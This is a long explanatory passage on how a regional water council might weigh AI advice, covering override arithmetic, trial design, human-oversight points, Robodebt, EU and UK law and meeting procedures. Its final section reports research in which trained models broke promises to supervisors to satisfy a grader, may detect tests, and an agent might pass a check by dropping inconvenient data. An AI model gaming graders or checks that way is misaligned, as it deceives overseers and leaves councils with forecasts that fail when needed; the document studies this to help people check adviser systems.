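Conversation may have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and an explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Still, the comparison is a reason to let members question the adviser system instead of handing them a finished recommendation.

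Writing may be another exception. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that health professionals rated the medical content of explanations about end-of-life care higher when physicians had revised an AI draft than when physicians or AI had written them alone. The 2024 meta-analysis also found better results for creating content than for choosing between options. A council might therefore gain more from working with AI on the text of a drought plan than from voting on its recommendations.

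These trials lag behind the technology, because stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A better model raises *a* and therefore the ratio members have to reach, so I don't expect newer models alone to make overrides more useful.

### Pooling judgements instead of overruling

Groups that combine several human and machine judgements can be more accurate than people or machines alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of different sizes and mixtures, using over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models for more than 2,100 written medical cases with known diagnoses. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, all-physician groups and all-model groups. Adding even one model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group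 of models.

According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining human and AI diagnoses worked because people and machines made different mistakes. When the AI models failed, a person often knew the answer. The gain was clearest for open-ended questions with many possible answers, presumably because wrong answers to such questions are less likely to match each other than right ones are.

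The override formula shows why pooling judgments differs from letting one person overrule the machine. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the person has the final say, they overturn 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice, a ratio of 4, and accuracy falls to 80%. If an override instead requires two such people who reach their views separately, both reject wrong advice 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and right advice only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The ratio rises to 16 and joint accuracy to 92.8%, higher than the machine or either person achieves alone.

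This depends on the people being fairly accurate and making independent errors. If the machine is right 90% of the time, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. If the second person always repeats the first one's mistakes, the ratio goes back to 4.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In simulations using ten earlier datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection, this method beat the usual one, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It did better on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

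Their figures also show how ordinary advice goes wrong. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Averaged over all cases, that means they overturned about 18% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2.5. The AI was right 77% of the time, so they needed a ratio of 3.3 to match it. By this rough arithmetic, people with advice reached about 73%, and the tiebreaker brought the result back to about 77%, level with the AI alone. It did no better because the errors overlapped. People and machines seem to get the same cases wrong, and tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

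Nine council members who read the same brief and then discuss it may provide far fewer than nine independent judgments. A private vote before the discussion would preserve more of their independence and take very little effort.

### What carries over to a council

All these experiments had an answer key, and Riedl and Weidmann's had one even for moral reasoning. The council will eventually learn whether a shortage comes, but it won't learn a correct answer to how much a small farm's losses should count.

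The member of the invented council who counts small farms' losses double prefers to wait unless the chance of a shortage exceeds 0.4. If the forecast is 0.35, that member votes against restrictions although the system recommends them. If a shortage follows, a simple scorecard records a bad override, even though the member accepted the forecast, weighed the losses differently and might reasonably vote the same way again.

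There are also reasons other than accuracy to want a human decision. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may regard individual human judgement as morally better or more legitimate, and may want someone who can step in when the data are wrong or a case is unusual. Judged on accuracy alone, a council that accepted every AI recommendation would score 90% in the earlier example and beat the council that used its own judgement.

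Council members probably make the same mistakes as people in the experiments when they judge the facts behind a decision, giving a machine's forecast the wrong weight and counting shared evidence twice. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to councils. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. Most of the experiments also tested individuals, who had no colleagues to argue with and no voters to face.

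### Running a trial

A council can test itself by running the adviser system in parallel with its normal work:

1. Decide in advance what will count as a right answer and when to check it. For the invented basin, this might be whether the reservoir would have fallen below a stated level by September without restrictions.
2. Run the system on every file. Store its recommendation, its forecast and the software version where nobody can edit them.
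3. Before members see the output or talk to each other, have each of them privately record a vote and a probability.
4. Show them the advice, let them debate and vote as usual, and note the reason for any override.
5. Once the outcome is known, ask someone outside the secretariat to score the system's recommendation, the majority of the private votes and the final decision.

This gives results for people alone, the machine alone and the two together, the three cases that Vaccaro recommends comparing in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Recording views first is common practice, used in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The private probabilities also help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. A member who gives the same chance of a shortage as the system but votes against its recommendation disagrees about values.

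Writing down a view may make members stick to it, so the trial tests a council that commits to a view before seeing the advice. To learn whether seeing the advice helps, the secretariat could withhold it on randomly chosen files, as the Dane County researchers did. Withholding advice would be hard to defend for a flood warning but easier for routine permits.

Two problems with scoring need attention from the start. First, some decisions, such as detention, prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If the council refuses a building permit, nobody learns how the building would have turned out. Second, good advice can look wrong afterwards. In the basin, restrictions are justified when the chance of a shortage is 0.4, yet no shortage follows in six years out of ten. It is fairer to score the forecast, for example by the squared difference between the probability and the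 outcome, counted as 1 for a shortage and 0 for none. A forecast of 0.4 then scores 0.36 if the shortage comes and 0.16 if it does not, and the better forecaster is the one with the lower average over many forecasts.

### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose a council wants to know whether its members have lowered accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. It could let the system's recommendation stand on one set of files and let members decide on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly 6,700 decisions in each set. At 80 decisions a year, about as many as SKAI's board handled in 2025, the test would take about 168 years.

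Scoring the recommendation and the final decision on the same files is more efficient, because the two scores can differ only where members overrode the recommendation. At the example's rates, the test would need about 2,600 decisions, which would still take 33 years. After five years the council would have about 30 overrides, of which perhaps 18 made the result worse and 12 made it better. If overrides were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

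Large effects are easier to detect. If a council overrode 24 of its adviser system's 80 recommendations in a year and 18 of those overrides were wrong, it would have fairly strong evidence against its own judgement. To detect smaller effects, councils that use the same adviser system could pool their records, provided they score decisions in the same way. They could also score the forecasts behind each decision, which are far more numerous, although 50 forecasts about one drought provide much less evidence than 50 about different droughts.

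## Choosing the points at which people decide

A council usually doesn't know how good its members' overrides are until years after it has to decide where they should spend their time. Voting on each recommendation is often a poor use of that time, because by then somebody has already set the system's aims, chosen its data, drawn up the options and fixed the threshold at which it recommends action. After the vote, people may still be able to veto the action, hear appeals against it or audit the results. People can therefore decide something at eight points, and nine part-time members cannot cover all eight for every file.

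### What people can know at each point

When members set aims and weights, they decide what counts as a loss and how much it counts. In the invented river basin, they would decide how much weight to give small farms' losses and what price to put on the wetland. Members know their principles as well at this stage as they ever will, and they don't yet know whom a given answer will favour this year, which should make agreement easier. This might take two or three meetings a year. If members skip it, a software default or a guess by the secretariat becomes the policy.

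Admitting data means approving the sources the adviser system may use. Members can ask when somebody last calibrated the gauges, which farms the crop survey missed and who paid for the figures. With an outside hydrologist's help, this takes perhaps a day a year, plus an hour or two whenever a source changes. If nobody does it, gaps in the data are very hard to spot later. A system without figures on private wells will forecast as if nobody pumps from them, and members who check the forecast against the same figures will find nothing wrong.

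People can also suggest options that past data do not contain. A farmer might propose that the city pay some growers to leave their fields unplanted for a season. The council can collect such ideas in a few weeks by holding a hearing. Without them, members may have to choose between two bad plans.

A threshold is the level at which a forecast leads to an action. Suppose the invented council can lower its reservoir ahead of a storm. The water it gives up is worth 2 million, and the empty space prevents 40 million of flood damage if the storm comes. Releasing water pays whenever the chance of the storm exceeds 2/40, or 5%. Software supplied with a threshold of 20% would keep the gates shut at a 10% chance, saving 2 million of water but accepting 4 million of expected damage. Members can work out the right threshold at one meeting in a calm month, which an operator can't do at three in the morning.

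People who approve individual actions may know things that aren't in the database, such as that a farm changed hands last week. Approval takes from a minute to several weeks per case, and the total time grows with the number of cases. Giving people less time for each case defeats the purpose of asking them. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people who have very little time to decide follow the algorithm's suggestions closely.

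A veto requires less of people than approval does, and it can work within minutes. The person holding the veto knows roughly what an approver would know, but looks less closely and may be out of practice when a veto is needed. If nobody is watching, a stuck sensor can cause a gate to open and stay open.

Appeals bring in the person who knows most about the case, usually within days or weeks. Without them, a household with an unusual problem has nobody to tell. But appeals reveal only the mistakes that people complain about. Say the invented council restricts 20,000 households, 2% of them by mistake. If one in ten of those 400 households appeals, the council hears about 40 mistakes and may conclude that the system works well.

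An audit can find the remaining mistakes. If staff check 500 restricted households at random, they should find about 10 mistakes, which suggests 400 in the whole basin (margin of error about 200 to 730). Auditors also know how things turned out, because they work weeks or months after the event. That is too late for many of the people affected, but without audits, a council can repeat the same mistake every season.

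### Five questions for choosing among the points

The right combination differs between kinds of decision, so a council should take each kind separately and ask:

1. *Is it a choice of values?* If so, members should make it themselves. Where possible they should make it before the forecast arrives, as a weight or a threshold.
2. *Can it be undone?* If not, somebody should approve it before it takes effect. If it can, appeals and audits may be enough.
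3. *How much time is there?* If the action has to happen before anyone could read the file, members should set limits in advance and leave a person on the loop to stop it.
4. *How many cases are there?* Multiply the cases by the minutes each one needs. If the total exceeds the hours available, people should approve the rule, check a random sample and hear appeals.
5. *Can members check the advice?* They need either a fact that the system lacks or a method of their own. If they have neither, the override evidence suggests that their approval will add little or do harm, and they should spend the time on data and audits.

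The answers can conflict. Nobody can undo a flood release, which is a reason to require approval first, but there may be no time to get it. The system then has to act without approval, since approval that arrives after the flood is useless. The council can compensate by narrowing what the system may do on its own.

### Three decisions in the invented basin

| | Seasonal plan | Hourly dam release | Household's appeal |
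|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of values? | Yes | In setting the limits, hardly in any one hour | A little, once hardship rules exist |
| Can it be undone? | Partly, since unplanted crops stay unplanted | No | Partly |
| Time available | Six weeks | Less than an hour | Two days |
| Cases a year | 1 | 8,760 | 300 |
| Can people check the advice? | Local facts yes, the forecast only in part | Not within the hour | Yes, by calling the household |
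| Who decides | Members, by vote | Software within limits that members set, with an engineer on watch | An appeals officer |

The members should spend most of their time on the seasonal plan. They can set the weights in winter, ask for options in February and vote in March. There is only one plan a year, so all nine members can spend six weeks on it, and at the hearing they learn facts from farmers that the system doesn't have.

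Approving every hourly dam release, at ten minutes each, would take one person 1,460 hours a year, about a third of them in the middle of the night. It makes more sense for members to set a range, say 20 to 60 cubic metres per second, and a maximum change of 10 in any hour. The software can act within those limits unless a duty engineer stops it, but needs the engineer's approval to go beyond them. If it wrongly raises the flow by the full 10 for an hour before the engineer notices, the dam loses 36,000 cubic metres of water, or about 14 Olympic swimming pools. The council can tolerate a loss of that size, and a monthly audit should show whether it keeps happening.

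In the third case, the software has cut a household's allowance to the standard drought level, and the household appeals because someone there needs a lot of water for dialysis at home. The appeal depends on a fact that is missing from the records, but an officer can confirm it with two phone calls. Restoring the water later wouldn't make up for a missed treatment, so the old allowance should continue until the officer decides. Council members should write the hardship rules and see how many appeals succeed and why, but they shouldn't hear such appeals themselves.

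### Robodebt

Australia removed officials from a very large number of individual cases. Its welfare agency pays benefits according to what people earn each fortnight, while the tax office records their earnings for the year. When the two records disagreed, officers used to ask for payslips before claiming money back. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, software sent the claimant a notice instead. If the claimant did not provide acceptable evidence, the software spread the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

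A hypothetical claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging the annual total of A$26,000 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without earnings. The software then issues a demand to repay benefits the claimant was entitled to.

The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

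None of this needed AI, since the formula was simple division. Senior officials pressed on with it although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might not fit the law. People therefore did decide on the rule, and decided badly, but the scheme removed the officer who would have looked at the payslips in each case. Putting officers back would have been expensive, because 20,000 reviews a week, at an hour each, would occupy more than 500 full-time staff. But checking payslips for a few hundred random cases before the launch would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The number of cases was a reason to automate, but there was a stronger reason not to, because the software lacked the payslips that could settle each case.

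Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not contest those rulings at a higher level, where they would have become public. The claimants who appealed won, but the government kept using averaging for everybody else until November 2019. In the invented basin, the appeals officer should report successful appeals directly to the members, who can change the rule.

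### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that it is mostly a mistake to require a person in every decision, though this is the natural response to a failure like Robodebt. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals and sorted them by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten on American risk scores for defendants and for children who may be suffering neglect. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. They don't define the word precisely, but they say reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

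According to Green, people cannot reliably do any of this. They can easily satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions with a token signature. Discretion often makes things worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants. Explanations meant to make human input meaningful can lead people to trust wrong advice more. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

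"Cannot" is a little too strong. In the Dane County trial the judge did better than the software, and Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of a child welfare tool's errors. Green's default of leaving doubtful cases to people alone is also open to question, because the override evidence suggests that people usually do better with a machine's advice than without it.

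Green also claims that human oversight helps bad systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy remain. Austria's employment service did something similar when it praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

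These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is. To measure that, we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected if nobody had promised a human check. London's local authorities show some sign of the mechanism. In *Humans in the Loop* (Nutt, 2025), Nutt, who works for their shared innovation office, LOTI, describes a trend towards naming an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for a system. Nutt fears that organisations will then take on riskier systems because they believe the officer has dealt with the risk.

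### Justification first, then public approval

Green would move the main human decision forward, to the moment when an agency proposes to adopt a system. The agency first has to explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in this decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, Green would rule out however accurate they become. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

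- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the machine can do most of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do so. Green suggests running experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring it after launch. Before using the system, the agency must publish its report and get approval from the public or an elected body. This requirement is modeled on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology, after a debate in an open meeting.

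In the invented basin, dam releases need little discretion once members have set the limits, so a well-tested system could run them under Green's scheme. The seasonal plan needs much more discretion, so members would need evidence that the AI's advice helps. Because they make only one plan a year, they will never get that evidence from their own results and would have to rely on exercises with past droughts or on other councils' records.

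Prior review adds delay, but once per system, while an approval step adds it to every file. Suppose the adviser system would improve the basin's decisions by 2.5 million a year on average, and the review makes the council miss one season. Suppose also that a faulty system would cost 5 million a year for five years before anyone noticed, and that the review would catch the fault. If q is the chance of such a fault, the review is worth its delay when

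25q > 2.5(1 − q)

which means when q exceeds about 9%. For a new product with no record elsewhere, a risk of that size is easy to believe. The sum looks much worse if the supplier changes the software every month and each change needs a public vote. A sensible compromise would be to hold a new vote only when the aims, data sources or thresholds change, and otherwise to rerun the new version on a fixed set of old cases. The council can also run the system in parallel during the review, so that the waiting time produces evidence.

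It is less clear whether Green's pessimism applies to councils. The evidence comes mainly from judges, police officers and others who handle individual cases, and Green defines oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. The paper explicitly distinguishes people's councils from this kind of oversight. Council members have weeks instead of minutes, can argue with each other and can cancel the supplier's contract. These differences should help, but that is still an assumption.

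In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and ordinary volunteers to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This finding probably does carry over to councils. If a council sees the chance of drought as a precise number and the farmers' losses as a paragraph of text, its members could give more weight to the drought risk, which would distort their choice between values.

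Green's remedy also needs adjusting for a council that AI advises. In Cambridge, the elected council approves tools for other people to use. A river-basin council would be approving its own adviser, after working with the supplier for months and perhaps announcing the project. Somebody else, such as the legislature that created the council, should give the approval.

### The moral crumple zone

A person's position in the process also affects who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a failure, who is blamed for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is Air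 France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that height had to take over without warning.

Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called the investigative work "sloppy", although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

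In the invented basin, the duty engineer is the person most likely to be blamed for something they could not have known. Suppose the software opens a gate too far, the engineer has four minutes to react after the alarm, and their screen doesn't show that an upstream gauge has failed. An inquiry would find that one person had the power to stop the release and did not. To guard against this, the council should write down in advance what each person in the process can see, what they may stop and how long they have. If the engineer could not have found out about the gauge in four minutes, the council members who approved that arrangement should be held responsible for the flood.

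Blame also affects whether officials follow the system's advice. Barot notes that if an organisation holds the algorithm responsible for a decision, departing from its advice can seem risky to the official, which gives them a reason to follow it. A council that wants its officers to override bad advice therefore has to defend them when a well-reasoned override turns out badly.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

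Most legislation still concentrates on individual decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. In the invented basin, the article could cover a household's water allowance, but it would not normally cover the seasonal plan, which applies to a whole valley rather than an identified person.

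A signature may not be enough to escape the rule on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks with credit scores, and bank staff decide on the loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court's test is how heavily the lender relies on the score. Barot takes the ruling to mean that the staff's involvement was not meaningful, because they never contested the score, but the practical lesson is similar. If the basin's appeals officer sided with the software every time, a household could argue that the software had made the decision.

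The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states seem to have resisted them. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). None of this is law yet, so the existing article still applies.

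The EU's AI Act regulates how suppliers design their systems. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Green found something similar in the policies that call for meaningful input. He criticized the Act's 2021 draft for not requiring anyone to test whether people can do these things.

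Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The Annex III uses include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in service before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime.

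Whether the basin's dam software would count as high-risk may depend on how the supplier describes it. Under the amendment, software is a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only optimises performance does not qualify. A supplier has probably accepted the duties if it sells the program as flood protection, but may have avoided them by selling it as a way to store more water. The council should check which description is in its contract.

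Canada's directive on automated decision-making sorts federal systems into four levels, largely by how serious and how reversible their effects are. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with high or very high impact require specific points of human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The government has since revised the directive. It would not cover a regional water council, but the council could also grade its decisions by whether they can be undone.

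The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now generally let a machine make significant decisions about people, but they must tell those people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter rules remain for health data and other sensitive information. These would cover the dialysis appeal, so a British council would need a person to decide it unless the patient explicitly consented or the council met a narrow legal condition.

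Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define the phrase but lets ministers do so by regulation. It sets a lower standard for the intelligence services, requiring only that a person has an opportunity to influence the decision, so approval without any real review would probably be enough. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns organisations that they can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point if they misidentify the actual decision. In one of its examples, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The sorting counts as the automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in it, even though doctors will treat the patients later.

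## Briefing members so that they judge the advice

Members can have the authority to decide at the right point in the process and still fail to use it. The invented river-basin council has six weeks, a hearing and a vote for its seasonal plan, but even diligent, honest members can end up approving whatever the brief recommends.

### How a council stops judging

One cause is automation bias. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. An AI gave a verdict that was right in 80% of the cases. In the cases it got wrong, seeing the verdict raised the share of wrong answers from 52% to 66% among the tutors and from 54% to 76% among the others. Most of these errors would have happened anyway because the cases were hard. The tutors' experience did not help them overall. They followed less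 of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, and when they could see the AI's verdict they got 70% of all cases right, against 74% for the others.

Another cause is lack of time. A three-hour meeting with 30 items on the agenda leaves six minutes for each, or 40 seconds of speaking time for each of nine members. If every item has a ten-page brief and a page takes two minutes to read, members need ten hours to prepare. A part-time member who can't find ten hours does best to accept the recommendations, like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

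The form of the brief can make this worse. If it recommends one option, members who dislike that option have to come up with an alternative during the meeting, without figures to support it. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI now narrows the options before leaders start choosing, so leaders should frame the problem first. Her article is an opinion piece without data, but the basin shows how this could happen. A brief that covers only whether to restrict water from 1 April or 1 May excludes the option of paying some growers to leave their fields unplanted.

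AI can also give leaders their own assumptions back in what looks like objective analysis, as the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warned in November (Time, 2026). Suppose the chair of the invented council already favours early restrictions and asks the secretariat for "the case for acting now". The adviser system produces that case, with charts. The other eight members see the charts but not the request, so they mistake the chair's opinion for a finding about the river. Attaching the exact prompts to every brief would take almost no effort and would let members see what the chair had asked for.

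A journalist asked how anyone can tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still in control. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that there is no simple way to monitor for good use, and that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is to surround them with a network that holds their power to account. That is probably right for a president who faces one grave decision. A council is easier to check because it handles dozens of similar files a year, and rubber-stamping leaves a pattern across them that nobody could see in a single file.

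### A meeting that starts without the advice

A council can arrange its meetings so that members have to think before they agree:

1. *First view.* Members get a page of plain facts. Each privately records a vote, a probability and any option they want the secretariat to examine.
2. *Marked analysis.* Members see the forecast with its range of uncertainty, and a list of the value assumptions behind the recommendation.
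3. *Opposing case.* Somebody who did not prepare the recommendation presents the best case against it.
4. *Vote with reasons.* Each member votes and writes a sentence or two about what settled the matter.

Recording each member's first view shows afterwards who changed their mind and in which direction. Whether it also improves decisions is less clear. Most experiments on AI advice record a first answer from every participant, so they can't show what difference recording one makes. The tiebreaker experiments by Berger and colleagues offer indirect support, since results were better when people and AI judged separately.

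For the invented basin, the marked analysis might give a 0.4 chance of a shortage, with a range of 0.25 to 0.55. Members would also read that restrictions are worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2, that this threshold is based on counting a million lost by a small farm the same as a million lost by anyone else, and that the figures leave out the wetland. They can then see that the whole range lies above 0.2, so doubts about the forecast are no reason to wait. But for the member who counts small farms' losses double, the threshold is 0.4, which is in the middle of the range, so a better forecast would be worth paying for.

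The evidence on explaining advice is mixed. When Chen and colleagues added written reasons to the AI's verdict, people followed more of its wrong advice, and their error rate when the AI was wrong rose to 75% for tutors and 80% for the others. They also rejected less of its right advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention such as an explanation helped people rely on AI appropriately, five found harm, and six found no clear effect. A council should therefore keep the persuasive prose in its briefs short. The argument for marking value assumptions is that members can't change a weight they don't know about. Chen and colleagues did not test such marking, and could hardly have done so with a task that had an answer key.

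A council also has to set aside staff time to check the sources. Bryson points out that even when a chatbot lists sources, there is no reason to believe it generated its answer from them. People can still open the sources and see whether they support the answer.

### One, three or five advisers

The evidence for hearing an opposing case comes from an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), which gave 260 people in Japan advice from a panel of one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant judged 50 cases of one type: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. For each case, participants gave a first answer, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and answered again.

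The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right in exactly 70% of the cases, but they differed on which ones. The language model GPT-4o turned their reasoning into sentences. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time.

On the income task, people with one adviser reached 70.6% accuracy and people with three reached 73.7%. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. On the reoffending task, the size of the panel made no significant difference. People with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any of the tasks.

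If the advisers' mistakes had been unrelated, the majority view of three advisers would have been right 78% of the time, and that of five 84%. People were right less often, presumably in part because models trained on the same cases share mistakes. A council that buys three adviser systems built on the same gauge data should expect shared mistakes too.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. This is how people with three advisers behaved when their own first answer differed from the panel's majority:

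| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more willing to stand by a right answer, but also more willing to stand by a wrong one. On income, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous but only 46% when it was split. With a split panel, people kept their own answer in 54% of cases where the majority was right and 60% where it was wrong. So dissent reduced conformity without making people much better at telling good advice from bad.

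With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The drop on income, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant. When the panel split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones on any task, and some participants said the disagreement confused them. These results favour giving a council one well-prepared opposing case rather than several competing analyses. But the participants were crowd workers deciding alone, and council members who can question whoever presents the opposing case may benefit more from it.

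Tsuchiya and Baba also gave three-adviser panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, and showed them to another 88 people. These changes did not affect accuracy.

Neither experiment tested asking members to give written reasons with their votes. It is still worth the few minutes it takes, because a sentence such as "I accept the forecast but count small farms' losses double" helps readers tell a disagreement about values from a mistake about facts. The sentences lose most of their usefulness if members ask a chatbot to write them.

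### Checking the adviser system

Members can follow this procedure and still be misled by a faulty analysis. Even if nobody has deliberately slanted the model, which would be a form of capture, training can teach it to tailor its work to whoever scores it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can learn to do what the task's designers intended, or whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader gives high scores to the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the outside which of the two the model has learned.

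In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty; in the other's, the reverse was true. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

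The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so more training had widened the gap from 16 points to 78. Both versions were unfinished, so the percentages do not describe any product a council could buy. The trend matters more, particularly if a supplier keeps training the adviser system on members' satisfaction ratings, because the members then become part of the grader.

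A council can run a simple version of this test. The secretariat gives the system the same river data twice, mentioning once that the chair wants early restrictions and once that the chair opposes them. If the forecast moves from 0.3 to 0.15, it has crossed the 0.2 threshold, and the chair's stated preference has changed the recommendation. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a capable model may detect a test in a prompt and produce whatever it predicts the testers want. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues put their claims into training documents rather than the prompt.

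Some systems also cheat to complete their tasks. An agent might have to adjust a drought model until its average error on past years falls below 5%. It could improve the model, or it could drop the two worst drought years from the data. Either would pass the check, but dropping those years leaves the council with a forecast that fails in severe droughts, when the council needs it.

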